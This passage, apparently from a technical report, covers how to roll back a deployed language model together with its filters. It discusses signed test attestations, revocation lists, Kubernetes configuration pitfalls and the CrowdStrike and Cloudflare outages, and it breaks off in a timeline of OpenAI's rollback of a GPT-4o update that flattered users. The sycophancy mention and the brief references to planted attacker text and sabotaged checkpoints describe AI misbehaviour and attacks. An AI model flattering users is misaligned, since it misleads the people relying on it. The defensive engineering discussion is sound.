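Test results should stay out of the manifest, because adding them would change the bundle's hash. Testers use that hash to name the bundle they tested, so a result added to the manifest would refer to a name the bundle no longer has. Results also keep arriving. If testers try a new attack on version 6 in November, the bundle should keep its name because its weights and defences haven't changed.

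Developers of the OpenSSF format have discussed the same question for model signatures. In *OMS model signature and other attestations* on GitHub, ralphbean considers a layout in which all the signed statements about a model accumulate in one file. If the model's signature covered that file, every new statement would break the signature. A company that passed the model on and wanted to drop one of the original publisher's statements would also have to drop the publisher's signature, as ralphbean points out in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*.

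The argument for a signature covering everything is that it would reveal when somebody had removed a statement. ralphbean answers that users who care about a particular statement can refuse any model that arrives without it. This works well for favourable statements, because the deployment software will refuse a bundle if someone has deleted its record of a passed test. But if someone deletes the record of a failed test, the bundle looks the same as one that never failed, so failures need a different kind of record.

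### A signed test result

An attestation is a signed statement that attaches a claim to a hash. The open-source project in-toto, which aims to secure the steps of software production, publishes a common layout for attestations, although it describes its attestation framework as still under development. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft design guide for ordinary software, explains the layout's four parts: a label for the format, the subject, the type of claim, and the claim itself, which in-toto calls the predicate. Software matches the subject by its hash, so renaming a file doesn't break the link.

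An attestation for version 6 could follow that layout, with plain labels here in place of the web addresses that the format uses for types:

```
{
  "type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": { "name": "shop support bundle", "sha256": "b6f0" },
  "predicateType": "adversarial test, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "attackSet": "sha256:77d1",
    "differentAttacks": 300,
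    "attempts": 300,
    "successes": 0,
    "finished": "2 October 2026, 16:40 UTC",
    "fullRecord": "sha256:e9b4"
  }
}
```

The last line gives the hash of the complete test record, which includes the grader, the attacker's budget and other details needed to interpret the results. This keeps the attestation short and makes any later change to the record detectable.

The predicate type in this example is invented. The in-toto framework already has a type for test results, with fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. That suits software tests, which either pass or fail, but it has no field for the number of attempts or the attack success rate, so an operator who uses it has to put those figures in a linked file.

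The tester signs the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), the signature ties the author's identity to the claim, and users start by deciding whether they trust that identity. A deployment system therefore needs a list of who may sign what. The shop might let the release team sign manifests, the test team sign results and the security team sign revocations. If one key could sign all three, anyone who stole it could both release a bundle and approve it.

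Private keys are a weakness because people lose or leak them. The OpenSSF working group recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that gives a signer a short-lived certificate tied to a login, so nobody has to guard a key for years. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of its model-signing software, which OpenSSF, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer helped develop.

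### Revoking approval without changing the bundle

Suppose version 6 passes its tests on 2 October and a new attack beats it on 20 October. The first attestation still accurately records the 2 October result, so the testers keep it and add a second one recording the failure. The security team then adds the bundle to a signed revocation list. Neither step changes the bundle's files or hash.

The revocation list has to be protected against someone deleting entries. The file proposed in the OpenSSF discussions for collecting attestations has one signed statement on each line, and Maruseac warns in OpenSSF's interview that somebody could just delete a line. An operator can reduce this risk by signing the whole revocation list, numbering its editions and giving each an expiry date, as The Update Framework does with its lists of current files. The deployment software then rejects a list with a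 missing line, because the signature no longer matches.

A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can hide a revocation, but if the list server breaks, it also soon stops all deployments, including rollbacks. A day might be a sensible compromise for the shop.

Because the manifest lists each part separately, the security team can revoke a single part as well as a whole bundle. If somebody steals the weights of version 5, one revocation entry with their hash bars every bundle that contains them, whatever filters it uses. The same approach can trace poisoned data if the operator has signed records of each model's training data. Maruseac described how GUAC, another OpenSSF project, could use such records to list every model trained on a given dataset. His example was data that had become too old, but an operator could also search for models trained on data that an attacker had altered,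 and so find the last release that never used it.

### A deployment rule

With these records, software can decide whether a bundle may start. The rule below is in pseudocode, a simplified form of program text:

```
admit(bundle, now):
    m = the bundle's manifest
    require: every file's hash matches m
    require: m has a valid signature from the release team

    r = the latest revocation list
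    require: r has a valid signature from the security team
    require: r has not expired, and its number is not lower
             than the highest number accepted so far
    require: r contains neither hash(m) nor any hash in m

    t = the newest test attestation for hash(m) and the current
        attack set, with a valid signature from the test team
    require: t exists and its result is PASSED
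    require: t finished no more than 30 days before now

    start the bundle

If any requirement fails, do not start it, and alert an engineer.
```

The rule uses the newest result for the current attack set because otherwise a bundle that passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday would still qualify. The 30-day limit is arbitrary. It should be shorter for a system that the public can attack than for one that a few employees use.

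On 7 October, the shop's engineers apply the rule to three bundles. All the files match their manifests, and the release team has signed all three bundles.

| Bundle | Contents | Revocation list | Newest test with the current attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6f0 | Version 6 weights, version 6 defences | No entry | Passed on 2 October | Start |
| 19ce | Version 6 weights, version 7 defences | No entry | None | Refuse |
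| d482 | Version 5 weights, version 5 defences | Weights listed as stolen on 5 October | Passed on 28 September | Refuse |

The second bundle is what the engineers would get by restoring only the weights. Its weights passed a test with the version 6 filter, and its filter passed a test with the version 7 weights, but nobody has tested the two together. The software finds no attestation for 19ce, so it rejects the bundle without needing a special check for mismatched parts. The third bundle has a recent pass, but the revocation overrides it.

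The rule becomes inconvenient when testers add an attack to the current set. The set's hash changes, so every bundle, including the one in service, lacks a pass on the new set. The test team could rerun everything, but it's quicker to accept a pass on the previous set if a second attestation covers the additions. During an emergency, that second attestation might come from the short test of the new attack on the old version. The 30-day limit also applies to an unused fallback, so the operator has to keep retesting it or it will be unavailable when the engineers want it.

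A check at start-up cannot catch a bundle that the security team revokes later, while the bundle is running. The operator can have the software repeat the check every hour and alert staff if the bundle fails. If the software instead switched the service off automatically, anyone who could add a false revocation could cause an outage.

The closest published description of such a rule is ralphbean's GitHub proposal, which follows a model from its first training to use inside a company. The company's security team checks the publisher's attestations and signs a summary, and its quality team runs its own tests and signs the results. Before the model goes into service, either the inference server or a gatekeeping program called an admission controller checks for both teams' signatures. The proposal covers performance tests in general but doesn't mention adversarial tests or revocation.

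### Ten versions of the weights and eight of the defences

Many operators number the versions of each part separately and mark each version as tested. An operator that has kept ten versions of its weights and eight of its defence configuration has 80 possible pairs.

If the shop tests each release before it goes out, and each release moves either the weights or the defences to the next version, the shop tests one pair at the start and one after each change, or 1 + 9 + 7 = 17 pairs. If some releases changed both, the number is lower and could be as low as 10. At least 63 of the 80 pairs have therefore never been tested, even though all ten versions of the weights and all eight versions of the defences have a tick.

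An engineer who restores old weights behind the current defences gets a tested pair only if those weights were in service after the defences last changed. This becomes less likely the further back the engineer goes, and less likely still when the serving stack has also changed. With five versions of the stack, there are 400 combinations of weights, defences and stack, and normal releases would have tested at most 21 of them, or about 5 per cent.

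The shop doesn't need to test all 400 combinations, because most would never be deployed and some wouldn't run. With one hash for each complete bundle, the deployment software will accept only the tested combinations. Testers can add the few others engineers might want in an emergency, such as the current weights with the strictest filter.

### What existing tools record

No single tool among those below keeps all three kinds of record together by default, though an operator can combine several of them.

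MLflow, a widely used open-source system, has a model registry that numbers each model's versions and links each version to the training run that produced it. Engineers can attach tags, and the MLflow documentation suggests labels such as "validation_status:approved", but such a tag doesn't identify the attacks that testers tried or the filter they used. The documentation describes no dedicated field for defence settings. MLflow also has a prompt registry with its own version numbers.

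An MLflow alias is a name, such as "champion", that engineers can move from one model version to another. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes similar movable names. If the live service loads whichever version is the champion, engineers can roll back the model by moving the alias to the earlier version, but the filters and the system prompt stay as they were. An alias also can't reliably identify the model in a test record, since "champion passed in April" may refer to a version that lost the name in May. A test record should therefore give the hash, or at least the version number.

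Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) cloud service for language models, has the opposite gap. Its guardrails are sets of filters that customers configure, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a numbered version as a snapshot of the customer's working draft. According to AWS's *Create a version of a guardrail*, the request to create a version has fields for the guardrail's identifier and an optional description, but not for the model behind the guardrail or a test result. A customer could write the bundle's hash in the description, but nothing would check it.

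AWS recognises that a setting can depend on the filter it was tuned for. Bedrock offers two filter tiers, Classic and Standard, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that customers may want to stay on Classic if they tuned certain thresholds for it and haven't retested them on Standard. The same caution applies when the model behind the filter changes.

Registries that follow Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards, normally used for packaged software, are a closer fit. An OCI package has a manifest that lists the hash of each file, and the manifest's hash identifies the package. ralphbean recommends storing a model's files in such a package and each attestation as a separate item that links to it. Developers can then add new test results without changing the package's hash. CNCF (2025), a foundation for cloud software, is developing a vendor-neutral standard called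 ModelPack for packaging models. An OCI registry stores the links but doesn't check the quality of the test results.

Each signature file in the OpenSSF signing format can currently hold only one claim, so a model with a long history may come with tens of files. Maruseac said the working group plans to put everything into a single file in version 2, including attestations that a model achieved a certain score or is a quantised copy of another model. Bean, of the software company Red Hat, has proposed code that collects the claims in one file. The group hasn't settled the format, partly because of the deleted-line problem and because some tools may not understand every kind of claim.

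SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for building software securely. Its *Verification Summary Attestation* defines a short certificate in which a named checker states that an item passed or failed a given policy at a given time. A server can then read one summary instead of every test result. The standard levels cover only how an item was built, but the format allows custom values, so an operator could define one for its adversarial tests. If the security team later revokes a bundle, its summary still shows a pass, so the server also has to check the revocation list.

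A machine-learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as training datasets, earlier models and software libraries. It is most useful after training data has been poisoned, when the operator has to find every release that used that data. CycloneDX, one common format, also has fields for performance measurements.

| Tool | What its identifier or signature covers | Where defence settings could go | Where adversarial test results could go |
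|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow registry | One model version | Tags or a written description | Tags or a written description |
| AWS guardrails | One snapshot of filter settings | In the snapshot, for the guardrail only | A written description |
| OCI package | All files in the package | Files in the package | Separate items linked to the package |
| OpenSSF model signing | All files in the signed list | Files in the signed directory | Separate attestations now, one combined file planned |
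| in-toto test result | Whatever hash the testers name | The configuration field | Lists of passed and failed tests, with rates in a linked file |
| SLSA summary | The item that the checker verified | The item itself, if it is the whole bundle | A pass or fail against a named policy |
| Bill of materials | The model and its ingredients | Extra entries, for filters that count as components | Performance fields in some formats |

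An operator could put the weights, defence settings and test results in one OCI package, sign its contents with an OpenSSF signature, record the tests in in-toto attestations and keep a separate revocation list. This design is based on the tools' documentation, and none of these sources reports an operator using it for security rollbacks.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature on a test result shows that the holder of a particular key signed that result. The signature is just as valid if the test was easy, the grader missed successful attacks, or the testers switched on a filter that customers don't have.

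Signatures also don't stop testers from choosing which results to publish. By the earlier calculation, a bundle with a true attack success rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of withstanding all 300 attempts. If someone runs the test 20 times with different random seeds, the chance of at least one pass is about 63 per cent, and that pass can carry a valid signature. To prevent this, the test team can sign a log entry before each run and publish every result, so that readers can see when a result is missing.

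Signing a model doesn't make it safe. In the OpenSSF interview, Maruseac explains that people can't find malicious behaviour by looking at the weights, and he gives two examples of attacks. In the first, several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers run some of the others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. A signature helps here if the user checks whose it is. In the second, interns sabotaged a colleague's training run by damaging a checkpoint. A signature made at the end of training can't reveal such damage, just as a hash can't reveal poisoned data.

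The deployment rule depends on dates, which can also mislead. Attested Delivery warns that in the first version of Sigstore's log, each entry's time comes from the log's own clock, which outsiders can't verify. In the second version, a separate timestamp service signs the time. An operator who enforces a 30-day limit should use a time from such a service, because someone who can change the date can make an old passing result look recent.

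### Checking the running system

Even a perfect record describes only the files in storage, and the system answering requests may not match them. An engineer may have changed a setting by hand, an intruder may have replaced a file after the check, or the software may have sent some requests to a different group of servers, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

The simplest protection is to check hashes when the model loads. Maruseac describes users who verify a model once, right after downloading it, and then keep it in storage that nobody can alter. He also hopes that PyTorch and similar software for running models will eventually check signatures before loading and stop if they don't match. Neither method is reliable if an intruder controls the server, because the intruder can make it report the expected hash while it runs other weights.

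Remote attestation addresses this by having a chip do the reporting. When the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it and passes the hash to the chip. The chip doesn't store these hashes as a list that someone could edit. It combines each one with the value it already holds:

*new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)*

The final value depends on every piece and on their order, and software can't set it directly. To check the server, the deployment system sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with its current value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer. If the value matches the one expected for approved software, the server started with that software.

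Measuring the operating system doesn't cover the model bundle, so the approved software also has to hash the weights and defence settings as it loads them, and add the manifest's hash to the chip's value. Some processors can encrypt the memory a program uses. Recent Nvidia graphics chips block outside access to their own memory and encrypt the data that passes between them and the processor. These measures, called confidential computing, are meant to stop even the machine's administrators from reading or altering the model.

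Apple uses a form of remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose measured software appears in a public log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to testing by running safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, so that outsiders can check which model and test program produced a score. If an operator tested and served a bundle in this way, the same hash could appear in the test result and in the live server's report.

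The report covers only what the machine loaded, so an attack that exploits a flaw in running software may leave the reported value unchanged. Researchers with physical access to servers have also broken several kinds of protected hardware. The shop's gateway, filters and billing tools may run on other machines, and each machine needs its own check, because a correct report from the server that holds the weights doesn't show whether somebody has switched off a filter elsewhere.

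Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then proves that a given reply came from those weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports producing such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for every customer message, but an operator could use it for occasional checks.

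Someone without access to the hardware can compare outputs instead. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent prompts to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, and compared the replies with those from the weights that Meta had published. They used a statistical test because a model's replies vary between runs. At 11 of the 31 services, the replies differed by more than chance would explain. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, further training or a fault in the serving software.

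The shop could use the same method after a rollback. While testing version 6, testers save its replies to a few hundred prompts, including some that the filters should block. Once version 6 is back in service, engineers send the same prompts through the route customers use and compare the replies. The ordinary prompts would help reveal the wrong weights or a changed serving stack, and the prompts that should be blocked would show whether the filters were restored too.

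## Which lessons of immutable infrastructure apply to model serving?

A check on the running system can reveal that somebody has changed a filter by hand, but only after the change. With immutable infrastructure, engineers prevent such changes by never altering a deployed component. Instead, they build a new version, put it into service and retire the old one. This makes rollback easier because the old version still exists unchanged. But engineers developed the practice for web servers, which are small and start within seconds, while large language models are much bigger and take longer to start.

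### Build once, test, replace whole

In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, the software developer Chad Fowler (2013) describes what happens to a server that stays in use for years. During an outage, someone edits a settings file to get through the night and means to record the change later. Scheduled jobs appear that only one person knows about. Eventually everyone is afraid to touch the machine, because nobody knows everything it does. Fowler's remedy was to create each server automatically and never change it afterwards. He borrowed the idea from functional programming, where a program can't alter data after creating it. His team had been moving towards this for four months, and he called the idea a work in progress.

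Ten days earlier, in *Immutable Server*, Kief Morris (2013) had set out a procedure for preventing configuration drift, which *Phoenix Server*, a companion article, defines as ad hoc changes that nobody records. Many companies already used tools such as Chef and Puppet, which repeatedly apply a written specification to running servers. Morris objected that no specification covers everything on a machine, so the rest can still drift. In Morris's procedure, engineers make every change in a base image, a master copy from which they can start any number of identical servers. They run automated tests on the image, and if it passes, they start new servers from that same image and discard the old ones.

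The consultancy Thoughtworks (2013) had already recommended immutable servers to its readers that May, and Morris credits a colleague there with the name. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits Fowler with the broader term and notes that it has no standard definition.

Morris makes an exception for settings that differ between servers, which he says should come from outside the image. He advises engineers to keep these settings few and to test changes to them where they can. For a web server, such a setting might be a database address. In a model service, engineers often treat the system prompt and filter thresholds the same way, so an operator could follow Morris's procedure and still leave most of the defence configuration outside the immutable image.

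### Blue-green deployment, canary release and desired state

In blue-green deployment, the operator keeps two complete copies of a service. Customers use the blue copy while engineers install and test the new release on the green one. The engineers then redirect all traffic to green. To roll back, they redirect it to blue, which can take seconds. Thoughtworks describes a similar process in which new servers replace old ones behind a load balancer, the program that distributes requests. In production, the old servers stay available until an engineer manually triggers their deletion.

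Switching back restores the old defences only if each copy has its own. If blue and green share one request filter, the switch changes the model but not the filter.

In a canary release, the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for trouble and increases the share in steps. If the new version crashes, few customers notice and the operator can withdraw it early. A canary release is much less likely to reveal a weakness to attack than a crash. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 attacks a day and sends 5 per cent of its traffic to version 7 for two hours, so that version 7 receives about four attacks. If 4 per cent of attacks succeed against it, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is only about 15 per cent, and the operator would still have to notice it.

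A canary release also keeps two versions in service at once. If each new conversation has a 5 per cent chance of going to the canary, someone who opens 60 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. An attacker who prefers either version can keep opening new conversations until they get it.

Another common practice is to record the service's desired state in a version-controlled file. Software compares this file with what is actually running and corrects any difference. To roll back, engineers restore an earlier version of the file, and they can see who changed what in its history. This works for a model service if one file identifies both the weights and the defences by their hashes.

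The automatic correction can cause trouble in an emergency. If an engineer tightens a filter by hand during an attack and doesn't update the file, the software may restore the weaker setting. *Deployments*, in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that runs programs across many machines, describes a similar case. If an engineer changes the number of copies of a program by hand and someone later applies the written file, the number in the file replaces the engineer's.

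### What Kubernetes restores

In Kubernetes, a Pod is a running copy of a program. A Deployment describes how many Pods should run, and its Pod template specifies the program and settings for each one. Kubernetes creates a numbered revision whenever the template changes and keeps ten old revisions by default. An operator can return to one with a single command, but according to the documentation, this restores only the template.

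Settings are often kept outside the pod template. Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* describes an object that stores non-confidential settings separately from the program, so the template contains only the ConfigMap's name. If an engineer edits the ConfigMap, the template stays the same and Kubernetes creates no revision.

Suppose the shop's version 6 uses a ConfigMap called "filter-settings", which sets the filter to block anything that scores above 0.5. For version 7, an engineer relaxes the threshold to 0.8. Then version 7 develops a fault, and someone runs the undo command. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the engineers had added a hash of the settings to the ConfigMap's name. The hashes are invented.

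| Step | ConfigMap with a fixed name | ConfigMap named by its hash |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6 in service | Template names "filter-settings", which contains 0.5 | Template names "filter-settings-c41a", which contains 0.5 |
| Version 7 released and filter relaxed | Template still names "filter-settings", which now contains 0.8 | Template names "filter-settings-9e27", which contains 0.8 |
| Undo | Version 6 runs with 0.8 | Version 6 runs with 0.5 |

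With the fixed name, the undo command works exactly as documented and produces a combination that nobody has tested.

ConfigMap edits reach running programs in different ways. If a program reads its settings from a file, Kubernetes updates the file after a short delay, but Kubernetes' *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap* warns that a program that reads its settings only at startup won't pick up the change. If a program receives its settings as environment variables, it keeps the old values until its Pod restarts. An engineer might therefore raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and see no effect, because version 7's Pods still use the old value. A rollback to version 6 would then weaken the filter, because it would start new Pods that read 0.8.

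Kubernetes' *Secrets and ConfigMaps* describes the solution in the last column, in which a tool called Kustomize adds a hash of each ConfigMap's contents to its name and updates the template to match. Each change to the settings produces a new ConfigMap and a new revision, so undoing the revision also restores the old settings. Engineers have to opt in, because Kustomize adds no hash to ConfigMaps they write by hand. Harness' *Renaming a ConfigMap creates a new copy* describes how Spinnaker, another deployment tool, by default gives each changed ConfigMap a new sequence number and keeps the earlier ones.

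The solution works only if the old ConfigMap still exists and nobody has edited its contents. A clean-up script that deletes unused settings can therefore make a rollback impossible. Kubernetes lets engineers mark a ConfigMap as immutable, which permanently blocks edits, but someone with enough access can still delete it and create a different one with the same name. A program can guard against that by hashing the settings it receives and comparing the result with the hash in the name.

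The same method works for weights, with some changes. A ConfigMap can hold at most 1 MiB, which is enough for a system prompt and a list of thresholds but far too small for weights or for the model inside a filter. For these, the template can contain the file's location and hash, and the server checks the hash when it loads the file. If the template specifies whichever model is labelled "champion" in the registry, rolling back the template leaves the current weights in place.

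A filter that runs in its own Pods needs its own Deployment, which has a separate revision history. Rolling back the model's Deployment doesn't roll back the filter. The revisions are also numbered separately, so revision 6 of the model may have run with revision 31 of the filter. The manifest solves this by recording which revisions belong together.

### Large files and scarce accelerators

Fowler's advice to throw servers away depends on being able to replace them quickly. A model server takes longer to replace, as these invented figures illustrate. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. A server that receives one gigabyte per second takes more than two minutes to fetch the file, and about as long again to hash it at the same speed. At that rate, a 200-megabyte web program would arrive in a fifth of a second.

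Suppose each copy of the model takes ten minutes to become ready, including loading and warm-up. The shop runs 20 copies, each on eight accelerators (the specialised chips that do a model's calculations), for a total of 160 accelerators. A complete blue-green pair would need another 160, which would be idle most of the time. By default, Kubernetes replaces Pods gradually, adding up to 25 per cent extra capacity during a change (here 40 accelerators) and keeping at least 75 per cent of the copies running.

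If the shop has no spare accelerators, Kubernetes can stop only five copies at a time and start five of the old version in their place. The rollback then takes four ten-minute rounds, during which the shop runs at three-quarters of its capacity and attackers can still reach version 7. It may take longer because a Pod keeps occupying its machine until it finishes shutting down. If the new Pods can't get the resources they need, the rollback stalls. Kubernetes reports this but takes no other action, so the operator needs separate software or a person to respond.

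A cheaper option for the shop is to keep version 6's weights on every server and check their hashes in advance, because disk space costs much less than accelerators. Another is to keep one copy of version 6 running, which takes eight accelerators. That copy could handle about 5 per cent of normal traffic, perhaps the requests that involve refunds, and testers could try a new attack on it immediately. Filters are usually much smaller than the model they protect, so a shop that can't afford blue-green deployment for its weights may well be able to afford it for its filters.

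### State that outlives a version

A Deployment usually runs a program that keeps no data of its own, so any copy can replace any other. *Configuration Management*, a guide to the subject, notes that every real system has state and that perfect reproducibility is therefore impossible for a complex one. Morris likewise tells engineers to decide which data must survive when they destroy a server. A model service has several kinds:

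| State | Can the operator keep it fixed? | What happens when the weights go back |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights for a particular task | Yes, as part of the bundle | An adapter trained for the newer weights may load on the older ones but behave differently |
| Search index, which finds documents for the model to read | Yes, as dated snapshots | An old snapshot lacks recent documents, and a current one may not fit an older search model |
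| Long-term memory about customers | Only by losing what it has learned since | The older model reads notes that the newer one wrote |
| Conversations in progress | No | The older model continues from the newer one's replies |

Adapters and search indexes can therefore follow the same rule as weights, but memory and conversations can't. Memory and conversations are a problem during an incident because they can contain text that an attacker planted. Tests of the old bundle won't have covered this unless the testers included such text. These points come from reasoning about how such systems work, not from reported failures.

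### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Defences also have to change quickly, sometimes within hours of a new attack. Two security companies built fast channels for releasing these changes, and both caused large outages with them. Neither outage was an attack or involved a language model, but both show what can happen in ordinary software when a company releases its programs carefully but its defence data instantly.

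CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of an intruder. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out Rapid Response Content, files of matching rules for new kinds of attack, which customers couldn't hold back in the same way.

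In February 2024, version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor introduced a new type of rule. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule in the tests and in the first releases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

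CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of sensors were online again.

Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older sensor still received the new file if they ran version 7.11 or later, so the older sensor didn't protect them. An operator who keeps well-tested old weights but sends the same filter update to every model version runs the same risk.

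Nobody had also tested the new rule file and the sensor together. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic validator, which checked the new rule against the 21-field definition instead of running it in a sensor. The sensor had passed Microsoft's certification tests, but with the rule files that were current on the day of certification. CrowdStrike has since said that it tests every new rule, releases rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. It also corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that number before reading them.

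### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has a bot-management system that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model reads a feature file, which lists the request traits it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

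On 18 November, a change to database permissions caused the program that built the file to list many features twice. The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200-feature limit of the software that read it. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack.

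At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy, the program that handles each request. This reduced the harm but didn't fix the fault, because the older proxy read the same file. It didn't crash, but it gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. The engineers had to roll back the file itself. At 14:24, they stopped producing new files. They tested an earlier file, sent it to the whole network and restarted the proxy, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

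Less than three weeks later, another Cloudflare outage affected 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular library for building websites. Red Hot Cyber reports that they released one change in stages, found that it didn't work with an internal testing tool, and caused the outage when they turned the tool off through the global configuration system.

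Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same pattern in both outages. New software went to employees first and then to growing groups of customers, and Cloudflare's systems withdrew it automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes, however, reached the whole network within seconds. The company decided to release configuration in stages too, and concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that this work was complete. By Cloudflare's own assessment, it would have avoided both outages.

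The plan also covers faulty files. Cloudflare wanted its software to use checked default settings and let traffic pass with a reasonable bot score. This is sensible for bot scoring, where the worst result is some unwanted traffic, but a refund filter that let everything pass would leave refunds unprotected. The shop's software should instead keep using the last valid filter settings, and switch off the refund tool if it can't load any.

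### Defences inside the bundle or updated separately

These cases support conflicting approaches. Morris's advice to keep few external settings suggests putting the defences inside the bundle, so that a rollback restores them along with the weights they were tested with. This rules out accidental mismatches between the two, and an intruder who wants to weaken the filter has to get a whole new bundle past the deployment rule.

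Immutable infrastructure makes small changes slow. If the filter settings are part of the model's Pod template, even a small change to a threshold makes Kubernetes replace every Pod and reload all the weights. In the earlier example, the shop would need 40 minutes to change one number. Running the filter in its own Pods avoids the reloading, but the operator still has to assemble, test and sign a new bundle.

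Rolling back a whole bundle can also remove newer defences. Suppose the shop restores version 6 in October with its April filter. That filter lacks the rules engineers added over the summer, so attacks that the shop has blocked for months may work again. Although testers approved this exact bundle, it may be weaker than the same weights behind the current filter. Under the deployment rule, the shop couldn't deploy the April bundle until it passed a test with current attacks, but the test wouldn't give the engineers a better bundle.

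Separate updates avoid both problems, because one new rule can protect the current version and every fallback at once. However, a faulty rule can break them all, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

Releasing a rule in stages may do less harm than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new attack arrives 30 times an hour and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, or 12 times an hour, and that a new rule stops it completely. If the shop extends the rule evenly across its traffic over half an hour, on average half the traffic is unprotected during that time, and about three more attacks succeed than with an instant release. If each one leads only to a small refund, the shop loses little by finding out whether the rule crashes the service. If a single success could do permanent harm, the shop can switch off the affected tool during the release.

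### Numbered defence releases

A middle course is to publish defences separately from the weights, but to treat each set of defences as an immutable release. It gets a number and a hash, nobody edits it afterwards, and testers try it with every set of weights that the operator might still restore. Each combination that passes becomes a bundle with its own manifest. For the shop, the results might look like this:

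| Defence release | Version 6 weights | Version 7 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12, first used with version 6 | Passed in April, fails against a July attack | Not tested |
| 14 | Passed | Passed |
| 15, in service now | Failed | Passed |

The table shows engineers that if version 7 develops a fault, they should restore version 6 with release 14. Version 6's original defences would expose it to the July attack, and the current ones have already failed with it. If release 15 causes problems, the shop can return to release 14 without changing the weights.

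The extra testing is manageable if few versions remain eligible. With one defence release a week, the shop needs 52 tests a year for one set of weights, 156 for three and 520 for ten. Kubernetes keeps ten old revisions by default, but a revision is a usable fallback only if the shop keeps testing it, so the shop should drop any version it no longer intends to test.

Some changes can go out before the full test. If engineers only lower the threshold of an input filter, it will still block every message it blocked before. The success rate of single-message attacks therefore can't rise, and the old test result is still a valid upper limit for them. The shop only needs to check that the service keeps running and that the filter doesn't block too many honest customers, and a canary release shows both quickly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a changed system prompt or a retrained filter, which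 may stop some attacks and let others through.

Not every defence belongs in a separate release. The differences between them suggest this division:

| Part | Where to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read activations | With the weights | Further training of the model can make them unreliable |
| System prompt lines that correct one model's flaws | With the weights | Another model may not need them, or may need different ones |
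| Text filters | Numbered defence release, with a threshold for each set of weights | They work on any model's text, but the best threshold varies |
| Tool permissions and rate limits | Numbered defence release | Engineers may need to tighten them quickly for every version |
| Lists that change every few minutes | A separate feed with automatic checks | They change too often for an adversarial test |

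This design is a proposal based on the outages and how the tools work. Hash-named and numbered settings are established in ordinary software, but none of the sources here reports an operator testing defence releases against several sets of model weights.

It would probably have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the sensor would have crashed in the first test that made it read the new rule. It fits the Cloudflare case less well, because a file that changes every five minutes has 288 versions a day, and nobody can run an adversarial test on each. The operator can instead limit the file's size, compare it with the previous version and have one server load it before the others receive it. Cloudflare's oversized file would have crashed that server. These checks catch files that break the software, but not a file that loads normally and leaves out a known attacker's address.

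## What goes wrong when a rollback is actually needed?

In April 2025, OpenAI put a new version of its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT, found within days that it flattered people, and went back to the version before it. The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise them whatever they say. No attacker was involved, but this is one of the few rollbacks of a large language model that a company has described in detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

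| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
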